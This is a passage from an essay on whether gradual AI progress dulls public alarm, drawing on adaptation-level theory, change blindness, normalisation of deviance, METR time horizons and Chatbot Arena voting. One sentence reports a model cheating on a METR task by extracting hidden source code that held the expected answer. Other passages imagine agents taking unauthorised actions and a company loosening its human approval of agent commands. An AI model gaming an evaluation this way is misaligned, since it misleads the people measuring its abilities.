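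In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the impact higher. This fits the researchers' explanation, but people who already worry about the climate may be quicker to see a shift in a graph. A graph about a lake that nobody skated on might also have had less effect. Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, emphasises in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* that something that used to happen no longer does, which feels more personal than a slope.

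The experiment is also a limited test of the boiling frog idea, because participants saw 80 years of winters in one sitting and had no time to get used to the change. The results show that the form of a record affects how serious a slow change looks, but not that it would have made someone who lived through those winters less complacent. The researchers leave the effect on people's actions to future work.

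People who see a vivid graph can also be badly wrong about what it shows. *Know Your Stripes?* tested "warming stripes", a popular graphic in which each year is a coloured bar, usually blue for cool and red for warm. In one of its studies, 315 people saw stripes and estimated how much the world had warmed since 1850. Their average answer was 6.14 °C, though the study counted only answers of 0, 1 or 2 °C as accurate. When the stripes were labelled with both dates and temperatures, 52.5% of answers were accurate, compared with 25.7% when they had no labels. Everyone saw some version of the stripes, so this comparison can't show whether the graphic caused the overestimates, but it suggests that vivid graphs should include numbers.

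### AI milestones that might work like the lake

Each winter the lake either froze or didn't, and people knew the lake well and were sorry when it stopped freezing. Few AI milestones have all of these features. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis was sudden, but it could happen only once, and most people had never heard of the hypothesis.

The International Mathematical Olympiad comes closer. Every July, someone could record whether any human contestant had outscored the best AI. The answer was yes in 2024 and 2025 but no in 2026, when AI models got full marks, which nobody can beat. A graph of AI scores would show three summers of improvement, whereas this record would show that people used to be able to outscore the best AI and no longer can. Still, far fewer people care about the olympiad than about skating.

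Some workplaces have a milestone that matters more to the people who work there. A software team, for example, could record each week whether anyone had written code by hand. Clark could have seen at a glance from such a record what he had missed while on leave. The record would make the change easier to notice, but it wouldn't reveal any danger, and some of the team might be delighted by the change.

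A record meant to reveal danger would have to track something harmful. Testers could build a copy of a bank's network and check every few months whether the best public model could break in and transfer money without help. Suppose this takes 50 steps and the model must get every one right, as in the earlier example. A small rise in accuracy per step would barely show on a graph, but the test results would go from mostly failures to mostly successes. This shift would be more than an illusion created by the choice of measure, because a thief who completes only 49 steps gets no money. Some AI companies set similar yes-or-no capability thresholds in advance.

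A milestone can become ordinary too, as the gold-level olympiad score did. After ten winters without ice, people see open water in January as normal for the lake. The graph in the experiment avoided this problem by showing the frozen winters alongside the ice-free ones. Reports of an AI milestone would probably need to show its history each time too, including the years before AI reached it.

Researchers could find out by repeating the lake experiment with AI. One group would see a graph of AI models' rising test scores, and the other would see a yes-or-no record of whether each of the same models had carried out a break-in. The researchers could ask both groups how much AI had changed and how worried they were, then invite them to write to their representatives. They could repeat the questions after several months of updates, because some participants might well have got used to the yeses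 by then.

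## How a moving baseline works, with a worked example

Moore and colleagues estimated how quickly people's baseline for the weather moves. The general theory of such baselines comes from the American psychologist Harry Helson, who began in the 1930s by trying to explain colour vision. *Harry Helson’s Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces how the theory spread from the study of perception to behavioural psychology and eventually economics.

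Helson called the baseline the "adaptation level", meaning the stimulus level that produces no reaction. People who have been lifting light weights may call a given weight "very heavy", while people who have been lifting heavy ones call it "very light". In Helson's formula, the adaptation level is the average of all the levels a person has experienced, and the reaction depends on how far the current level is from that average. According to *Psychophysical research and map reading analysis*, the average also includes the background and whatever people remember. For a chatbot user, these could be the other answers she has read that day and her memories of older models.

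Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, object that Helson's formula ignores time, so a fancy dinner last year counts as much as one last week. This matters when something keeps improving. Suppose AI starts at level 0 and gains one unit a month for four years. It would then be at level 48, but the average of all past levels would be about 24, and the gap would keep widening. Under Helson's formula, people would find AI more astonishing every year, which is the opposite of shifting baseline syndrome.

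### A rule that favours recent experience

A widely used alternative gives more weight to recent experience. Let X be the level of AI that a person meets this month and B her baseline. After each month, the baseline moves a fraction k of the way towards what she has just met:

new B = B + k × (X − B)

Her surprise is the gap X − B. If k is 1, her baseline is always last month's level, and if k is 0, it never moves. With k = 0.2, each month counts 80% as much in her baseline as the month after it.

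Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the rule with k = 0.5 and a week of, say, encyclopedia sales. A salesman who is used to selling three a day sells three on Monday, five on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday, four on Thursday and five on each of the last three days. Tuesday is a good day because five sales are two above his baseline. But Wednesday's 12 sales raise his baseline so much that it is still 6 on Friday, when five sales disappoint him. By Sunday it has fallen to 5.25, and five sales seem almost normal.

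Now suppose AI improves by g units every month. If this month's surprise is S, the baseline's adjustment reduces it by kS and new progress adds g, so next month's surprise is S − kS + g. Surprise settles when kS = g, at g/k. With g = 1 and k = 0.2, it settles at 5 units, or five months of progress, so the person is then comparing today's AI with the AI of five months ago.

If AI's level instead grows by a fixed percentage each month, surprise grows with it. When the level X rises at rate r a month, progress adds rX to the gap, so next month's surprise is S − kS + rX. For surprise to stay a fixed share of the level, it must also grow at rate r, so next month's surprise must equal S + rS. Setting the two equal gives S/X = r/(r + k). With r = 5% a month and k = 0.2, surprise is 20% of the level, or 20 units when AI is at level 100 and 40 units when it is at 200.

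Whether this person becomes more surprised over time therefore depends on whether she notices gains in units or in percentages. Helson usually worked with logarithms, which turn equal percentage gains into equal steps. On that view, steady exponential growth would keep surprising her by the same amount, and only faster growth would surprise her more.

### Twelve small steps or one large one

The argument for under-reaction compares gradual progress with the same progress arriving all at once. Suppose AI gains 12 units a year and k is 0.2. The table shows the results once the pattern has settled. For the last column, we assume people become alarmed only when their surprise exceeds 8.

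| How the 12 units arrive | Highest surprise | Lowest surprise | Average surprise | Months a year above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit every month | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 units every quarter | 6.1 | 3.9 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 units every half-year | 8.1 | 2.7 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 units once a year | 12.9 | 1.1 | 5 | 3 |

After the yearly step, surprise starts at 12.9, slightly more than 12 because a little is left over from the year before. It falls by a fifth each month, to 10.3, 8.2 and then 6.6.

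The average is the same in every row because each unit of progress causes the same total surprise whenever it arrives. It adds 1 in its first month, 0.8 in the second, 0.64 in the third, and so on, for a total of 1/k, or 5. Splitting a jump into small steps lowers the peak but leaves the total unchanged.

If alarm were proportional to surprise, gradual releases would cause as much total alarm as sudden ones, spread more evenly over time. They reduce the total only if surprise must pass a threshold to cause alarm, or at least if alarm grows faster than surprise. A threshold is plausible where attention is limited, as with a newspaper that has one front page or a committee that can hold only so many hearings.

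Even with a threshold, small steps hide progress only if it is slow enough. If AI gained 24 units a year in monthly steps of 2, surprise would stay at 10, above the threshold all year. A single yearly step of 24 would keep surprise above the threshold for only six months, so at that pace gradual progress would cause more months of alarm than sudden progress.

These results depend heavily on k, and both its value of 0.2 and the threshold of 8 are invented. If baselines for AI moved as slowly as the two-to-eight-year baseline for weather, k would be between about 0.01 and 0.04, and steady monthly progress would produce a surprise of roughly 24 to 96. Single encounters may matter little, since *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that voters were no harsher just after seeing a stronger model.

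The rule may also be too simple. Viktor Sarris found in 1967 that extremely heavy or light weights affected people's judgements less than Helson's theory predicted. Yet some extreme experiences stay with people for decades. Frederick and Loewenstein cite Allen Parducci's account of Russians who lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution and apparently felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing themselves with their former wealth. Someone amazed by her first conversation with a chatbot might likewise keep comparing later ones with it long after the rule would give it almost no influence.

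People may also have more than one baseline. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a woman who earned $20,000 for six years, then $50,000 for two, and now earns $40,000. They think she probably compares her pay with both earlier salaries, not with some figure in between. Similarly, an AI user could find a new model dull compared with last month's and astonishing compared with the one she used in 2022. She may make whichever comparison she is reminded of, and the rule doesn't account for this.

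### Being unsurprised but worried

A person who notices the trend can stop being surprised by steady progress. If she knows that AI gains one unit a month, she can base her expectations on next month's predicted level instead of past levels, and her surprise will be 0 instead of 5. Only a change of pace will surprise her. A release that gains just half a unit will disappoint her, even though it is the best model yet.

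There is some evidence that expectations can drive adaptation in this way. Siegel and colleagues gave rats slowly increasing doses of heroin until the rats could survive amounts that would have killed them at the start. But the same dose was often fatal when it came at an unexpected time or in a new place. The rats' bodies had apparently been preparing for the drug in response to familiar cues. Frederick and Loewenstein call this "feedforward" and think something similar happens with feelings. Prisoners, for example, often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, perhaps because they have already begun to compare prison with freedom.

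Someone who expects progress can still be alarmed by where it leads. Suppose she believes AI will be able to shut down a country's power grid at level 100. It is now at level 40 and gains 12 units a year, so she expects it to reach 100 in five years. Her alarm may well grow as the date approaches, even though no release surprises her. Another person could expect the same trend and stay calm because he thinks engineers will have secured the grid by then. The third premise of the argument, that alarm depends on how unusual a step seems, is false for both of them.

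Frederick and Loewenstein's version of the rule can allow for this by adding a constant for how good or bad an experience is in itself. They point out that an average pizza is still enjoyable, whereas people judge an exam mark mostly against the marks they usually get, so the constant is large for pizza and small for exam marks. With AI, the "constant" might rise as the systems become able to do more harm. Alarm could then increase while surprise stayed at 5.

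People can go on minding something they fully expect. In a 1982 study of traffic noise, Neil Weinstein interviewed residents four months after a highway opened nearby and again a year later, when the traffic can hardly have surprised them. They were just as irritated the second time, and the share who said they would never be able to adjust had risen from 30% to 52%. In case the first interview had drawn their attention to the noise, he also interviewed two separate groups once each, one at four months and the other at 16 months. Fewer than a third of the first group mentioned the noise without prompting as something they disliked about the area, compared with more than half of the second.

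### Habituation to a repeated signal

Unlike a moving baseline, habituation weakens a person's response in general. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a man in a seven-foot prison cell. At first he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell seems hardly any better. Once his baseline has moved, he is less unhappy and would be keen to get the larger cell. If he had habituated instead, he would be less unhappy but wouldn't much care which cell he had.

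A sudden leap in AI could distinguish shifting baselines from habituation in the same way. People whose baselines had only kept up with recent models would react strongly, while people habituated to AI news would still react weakly. Habituation also doesn't require progress, since hearing the same warning every week could be enough to cause it.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists the standard signs of habituation. The response declines towards a floor as the signal repeats, declines faster when the signal is more frequent, and recovers at least partly after a break. Within a session, weak signals also lose their effect faster than strong ones, and according to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, very intense signals may not lose their effect at all.

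This suggests that a security team would start to ignore hundreds of mild daily alerts about its AI agents, take them more seriously again after a quiet month, and still respond to a real break-in. But the advantage of strong signals may not last. In a simulation in the same paper, the response to a strong signal declined less than the response to a weak one within a session, but more from one session to the next. AI incidents that make the news weeks apart may be more like separate sessions.

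Alarm can weaken with exposure. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a 1974 study by Edward Krupat in which people who had already faced a threat rated the same situation as less threatening. Their skin also conducted less electricity, which suggests they were physically calmer and hadn't merely changed how they used the rating scale. This is better evidence for the third premise than the highway study is against it, because Krupat's participants were judging a threat, not putting up with a nuisance. However, the result doesn't show whether they had become less sensitive to threats in general or now compared each one with something worse.

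### Failing to see a slow change

People can also miss a change while looking straight at it. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing slowly changed over 12 seconds. In one experiment an object, such as a chimney, faded in or out, and in the other something changed colour. The participants knew there would be a change and were searching for it.

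| How the change happened | Objects appearing or disappearing | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% found | 92% found |
| During a quarter-second blank screen | 57% found | 41% found |
| Gradually over 12 seconds | 64% found | 31% found |
| Guesses from a single picture | 16% correct | 20% correct |

Gradual colour changes were the hardest to find, with a success rate not far above guessing. Larger changes were no easier to spot than smaller ones. Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a gradual change assume it will catch their eye, so they don't try to memorise the picture. One participant in a pilot study found a better method, which was to study the picture at the start, close their eyes until the film had finished and then compare the final picture with what they remembered.

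This would predict that someone who uses every version of an AI notices less change than someone who returns after a long break. Clark's experience of coming back from paternity leave fits, but one anecdote is weak evidence. The colour experiment is also weak evidence, because it had only 12 people in each group and its result only just reached statistical significance. In the experiment with objects, gradual changes were slightly easier to find than changes hidden by a blank screen, but that difference could easily be chance.

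The comparison with AI is flawed because companies announce and number their new models, which draws attention to the change in a way that letting the chimney fade does not. The comparison fits unannounced updates better. For example, the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than it had in March, under the same product name.

### Concepts that stretch or shrink

People may see every example clearly and still change what they count as dangerous. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students up to 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half came from the blue end. For some students, the researchers then cut that share to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

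The effect was hard to prevent. It occurred even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer. It also occurred when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent, although the money weakened it. The same thing happened with more complex concepts. When threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

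The reverse result matters more if dangerous AI behaviour becomes more common. In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, suppose a company asks staff to read records of what its AI agents did and flag any "unauthorised action". If blatant cases, such as stealing a password, become common, reviewers may stop flagging an agent that merely opens a folder it had no reason to open, even though the written definition hasn't changed.

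This is only an analogy, because Levari and colleagues tested the increase on 22 students using coloured dots, not threats or ethics. The effect was about the same size when they made blue dots rare abruptly instead of gradually, so the study doesn't clearly support the idea that gradual change is to blame. If that also holds when examples become common, a sudden increase in dangerous behaviour would narrow people's idea of danger about as much as a slow one would.

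Feedback can reverse the effect. In many tasks where people search for something, such as a tumour on a scan, they become less willing to report it when it is rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) studied why the dots had produced the opposite result. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, they found that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar pattern in a large online study of skin lesions. With feedback, participants reported fewer cases when cases were rare. Without it, they reported slightly more, but the difference was not statistically clear.

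Reviewers of AI agents would therefore be most likely to start counting fewer things as dangerous where nobody checks their decisions. If an agent crashes a website, reviewers find out within minutes, but if it opens the wrong folder and does no harm, they may never find out. A company could address this by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' work and telling them how they did.

### Normalisation of deviance

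Organisations can also relax their own rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas.

The design did not allow for hot gas to damage the seals, but engineers found such damage as early as the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable and kept flying. When more damage appeared on later flights, they and their managers widened what they accepted. Vaughan concluded that they had mostly followed the proper procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The night before the launch, some engineers did object that the cold could stiffen the seals, but managers overruled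 them.

People in this position may remember the original rule well, but they are misled because they broke it and nothing terrible happened. The space shuttle programme had 24 safe flights before Challenger's last one, but these were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, there would be about an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.9^24 ≈ 0.08).

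An AI company could follow the same path. Suppose it requires a person to approve every command that an agent runs. After a month without trouble, it waives approval for reading files, then for editing them, and finally for everything outside the payment system. Each exception may be reasonable, since trouble-free use is some evidence of safety. But the company risks treating each exception as the new rule and never asking whether it would have accepted them all at the start.

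This could happen no matter how alarmed the public was, and even if the AI model never changed. The evidence would be in the company's records, not in opinion polls. An outsider could compare the limits the company set before testing a model with what it did when the model exceeded them, and check whether the company had new evidence of safety or had only been lucky.

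## Does AI progress reach people in small steps?

The worked example assumed that AI gains one unit of ability a month, but AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose a scale. AI has improved in a fairly straight line on one well-known scale, while on another the same models stayed near zero for years and then rose sharply.

### A steady line and a steep curve

Progress follows a straighter line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together, so it can compare models released years apart even when no single benchmark suits both.

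ECI scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch found that progress sped up in 2024, around the time companies released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

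The steep curve comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long each task takes. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

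GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, another third on no attempt, and the rest on some attempts. So it didn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long the model worked.

*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, gives METR's estimates up to GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimates for two Claude models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest figure, which comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

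| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Measured in hours of time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress before it. In ECI points, the same step would be about six points, less than a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, if each doubling of the time horizon is worth roughly five points, as it was when Epoch launched the index. Opus 4.6 can therefore be accurately described as a modest step or as the biggest ever, depending on the measure.

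Counting in doublings doesn't fully solve the problem, because some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

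The latest time horizons are also very uncertain, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours when counting cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours when counting it as success. In one task, the model cheated by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

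Researchers know how fast AI time horizons are growing better than they know how long the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data under different assumptions, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Growth has also been speeding up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and Faisal reports about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for late 2026.

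This acceleration surprised even people who follow every release and so see progress at short intervals. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### How steady gains can have sudden effects

People mostly notice what AI can do for them or to them, and that can change suddenly even when ability rises steadily. Chess ratings show why. A player's expected score in a game, counting a draw as half a win, depends on the difference between the two ratings:

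expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Suppose a chess program starts with a rating of 1200 and gains 200 points a year, while its human opponent stays at 2000.

| Years of improvement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's expected score | 1% | 3% | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

After two years the human still wins almost every game and may think the program has hardly improved. Three years later she loses most of them. The program gained 200 points every year, but a graph of its scores would be S-shaped. If she had improved at the same rate, the program would still be scoring 1%.

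Scores on a fixed benchmark follow a similar curve. Epoch points out that when scores are near 0% or 100%, models with a wide range of abilities get almost the same result. The rise in the middle is steeper on some benchmarks than on others.

Outside benchmarks, how steeply an AI's success rate rises should depend on how varied its targets are. Against a single target, such as the copy of a bank's network described earlier, the rate could rise sharply within a few releases. But the world's websites range from badly protected to very secure, so the share that the AI could break into would rise more gradually.

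The same new model can therefore seem like a small step to one person and a huge one to another. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may have been getting good answers for years and see no difference, while a programmer may find that the model can suddenly do most of her job. Both could be right about their own tasks without having a good idea of how much the model had improved overall.

### The disappointment over GPT-5

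OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people were underwhelmed. *New Scientist* wrote that its modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the *New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. On launch day, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) quoted the researcher David Bader as saying improvements were "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases".

Epoch AI compared the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The time horizon grew 36-fold in the first period, which lasted 34 months, and 25-fold in the second, which lasted 29 months. Those gains are about 5.2 and 4.6 doublings. By this measure, progress hadn't slowed, since the average doubling took 6.6 months before GPT-4 and 6.2 months after it.

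Some other comparisons made GPT-5 look worse because GPT-4 had already scored highly. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 got nothing right, GPT-4 got 67% and GPT-5 got 93.4%. GPT-5 would have needed a score of 134% to match GPT-4's gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a harder coding test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. However, Epoch favoured benchmarks that the earlier model had struggled with, which tends to make gains look large.

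The main difference was in the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. Lovely counts at least 136 models that had beaten GPT-4 on another composite score by the time GPT-5 came out.

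Lovely argues that these small steps hid a large gain. People compared GPT-5 with rivals released in the previous few months, found that it wasn't better at everything, and concluded that progress was slowing. That comparison is useful for choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how much AI has improved since 2023. The name GPT-5 also created expectations. Understanding AI suggests that OpenAI should have given the name to o1, the reasoning model it announced in September 2024, which was a dramatic improvement. People might then have seen the same progress as one large jump followed by smaller ones.

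The gain may also have been smaller in reality, and Fithian's results give some support to this. Much of the growth from GPT-4's 5 minutes to GPT-5's 137 minutes fell in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Only the growth from 30 to 137 minutes, less than a fivefold increase, was clearly outside that range. By contrast, GPT-4's progress over GPT-3 included a 13-fold increase, from 9 seconds to 2 minutes, before it reached that range.

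GPT-4's improvements may also have mattered more to ordinary users than GPT-5's. Lovely notes that the original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and that fixing this made chatbots popular. Someone who wanted help with emails in 2025 already had a model that could follow instructions and write well, so there was much less for GPT-5 to fix.

But GPT-5 may have been a larger step for people who didn't pay for AI than it was for reviewers. Washington Examiner's *Chat GPT-5 is more about technology diffusion than innovation* says that 98% of AI users have only a free account, and that GPT-5 would introduce general users to AI reasoning. Wildeford makes the same point in the title of *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, though he found nothing exceptional in its benchmark scores. A subscriber could have moved from GPT-4 to o1 to o3 to GPT-5, while a free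 user might have gained almost a year of progress in one day. The journalists who judged the step too small had probably tried most of the models in between.

Researchers could test these explanations by having ordinary users try their own requests on GPT-4 and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. If the users strongly preferred GPT-5, they probably missed a large gain because it came in small steps. If they could hardly tell the models apart, most of the gain must have been in things they didn't ask for.

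Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lovely notes that Trump soon decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, but the order of events doesn't show that GPT-5's reception influenced him. GPT-5's small lead over its rivals was little evidence of how dangerous it was, because the best model may be only slightly ahead even if every company has one that can help to make a weapon.

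### Progress in tasks that most people never try

Lovely argued in *Time* in January 2025 that much AI progress was becoming invisible to non-experts. The largest gains were in areas such as programming and mathematics, where most people can't set a hard enough problem or judge the answer. A model that goes from failing a graduate physics exam to passing it may still give the same advice on removing a wine stain.

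Not knowing what AI can do is different from habituation, because people can't get used to something they have never encountered. Suppose two people watch an AI agent find and fix a fault in a large program. One is a programmer who has seen agents do this every day for a year, and the other has only ever used AI to write birthday messages. If neither has been worried about AI, the programmer's reason may be that they have got used to what it can do, whereas the other person didn't know it could do this. The demonstration would probably surprise only the second person.

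People could still respond weakly to progress they don't see, but the first premise of the argument for under-reaction, that progress reaches people in small steps, would be true only of the programmer. The person who uses AI to write birthday messages may see no progress for years, and then a great deal at once when her employer gives half of her work to an AI agent.

Ordinary users may also see little progress because AI has improved less at real work than on tests. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs are messier. Hong tested six models, including the two highest scorers on the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

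Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives the best models in September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours, at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The 26.7 hours is an estimate, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Some of the progress that people haven't noticed may not have reached their work yet.

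### Large jumps and models that companies hold back

Some steps have been large even for people who follow AI closely. One example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. That is more than four times as long as a model typically stays at the top of the ECI. A step that large could cause enough surprise to cross a threshold that monthly steps would never reach.

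However, Epoch found it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in the first place, so the jump may have been confined to one part of hacking. Most people also couldn't use the model and may only have read about the jump, while security engineers at the selected organisations could watch it break into their own software.

The mathematics results of October 2026 were a more public jump. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in one day, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. If success on these problems follows an S-curve, 9% is near the bottom, and a modest improvement in the model could add many more successes.

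Benchmarks gave little idea of what was coming. About a month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Even a much stronger model could gain at most two more points. The same announcement said that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems, so mathematicians who were paying attention had some warning.

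OpenAI also made the October jump look larger by publishing all the results at once. If it had posted each result as soon as the model found it, the model's ability would have been the same, but mathematicians would have seen a stream of solved problems instead of hundreds on one morning.

Moreover, OpenAI had not released the model that wrote the manuscripts. Similarly, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it already had GPT-4, a far more capable model that it released a few months later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that held back its new models for a year would then release one with about ten times the time horizon of its last (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

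Competition discourages long waits between releases, since a company that waits a year may lose its customers to rivals. But Lovely warns that a company whose AI could automate AI research would have a strong reason to keep it secret and use it to get further ahead. The public might then see hardly any progress for a year, followed by an enormous leap. The company's staff would have used each version in between, so they would be most at risk of getting used to the changes.

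## Have people raised what they expect of AI?

People who keep up with new versions of AI seem to become harder to please. The best evidence comes from the website Chatbot Arena. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu analysed 1,260,967 votes on frozen models from May 2023 to August 2024. Because the models stayed the same, any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their questions, or how the website and the companies delivered the answers.

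The study is relevant to the second premise of the argument for under-reaction, that people judge each step against recent experience and so find it ordinary. It directly measures people's standards, which may rise because their baselines have risen but can also rise for other reasons.

### Votes on models that never changed

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, and the site picks two models, A and B, to answer it. She can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and she learns the models' names only after voting, so their reputations can't sway her.

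The researchers counted 106 of the 129 models on the site as frozen. Companies presented 33 of these as fixed, dated versions, and anyone could download the other 73. They excluded the remaining 23 models because the model behind each name might have changed. That left 2,231 different pairs of frozen models.

The researchers take a vote of "both are bad" to mean that neither answer met the voter's standard. Suppose a voter privately scores answers out of ten and accepts those with at least a 5. If two answers get a 6 and a 4, she votes for the 6. If she later demands a 7, she rejects both, even though she still prefers the 6. A rising standard should therefore produce more rejections without changing which model tends to win when voters do pick a winner.

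This is largely what happened. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and by August 2024 it was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. The average share for the whole period was 17.1%. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties hardly changed.

Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this long-run figure combines many overlapping pairs. But 14 pairs received at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, so the researchers could compare these periods directly. The rejection rate rose for all 14 pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, close to the main estimate.

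In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, and this share didn't change over the year. If voters had become careless, the share should have drifted towards a half. In 2023 it fell by as much as 9.4 points and only partly recovered, but just 8% of the votes came from that year.

The 24,508 voters whom the site recorded over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, which suggests that the trend didn't come only from enthusiasts voting first and sceptics later. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, harshness rose by 2.30 points a month, though this figure comes from only 11,642 votes. The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" could be a whole family or office.

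Newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Their chance of rejecting the same pair rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They can't have learned to be harsher by voting on the site, so they probably already were when they arrived, perhaps after using ChatGPT at home or work.

Seeing one strong model made no such difference. The site chose which models each voter saw, so the researchers could check whether seeing a better one by chance made a voter harsher on the next vote. When the previous pair was rated 100 points higher, the chance of a rejection was 0.11 percentage points lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fits a baseline that draws on many experiences, as in Helson's theory, better than one that jumps with each new model.

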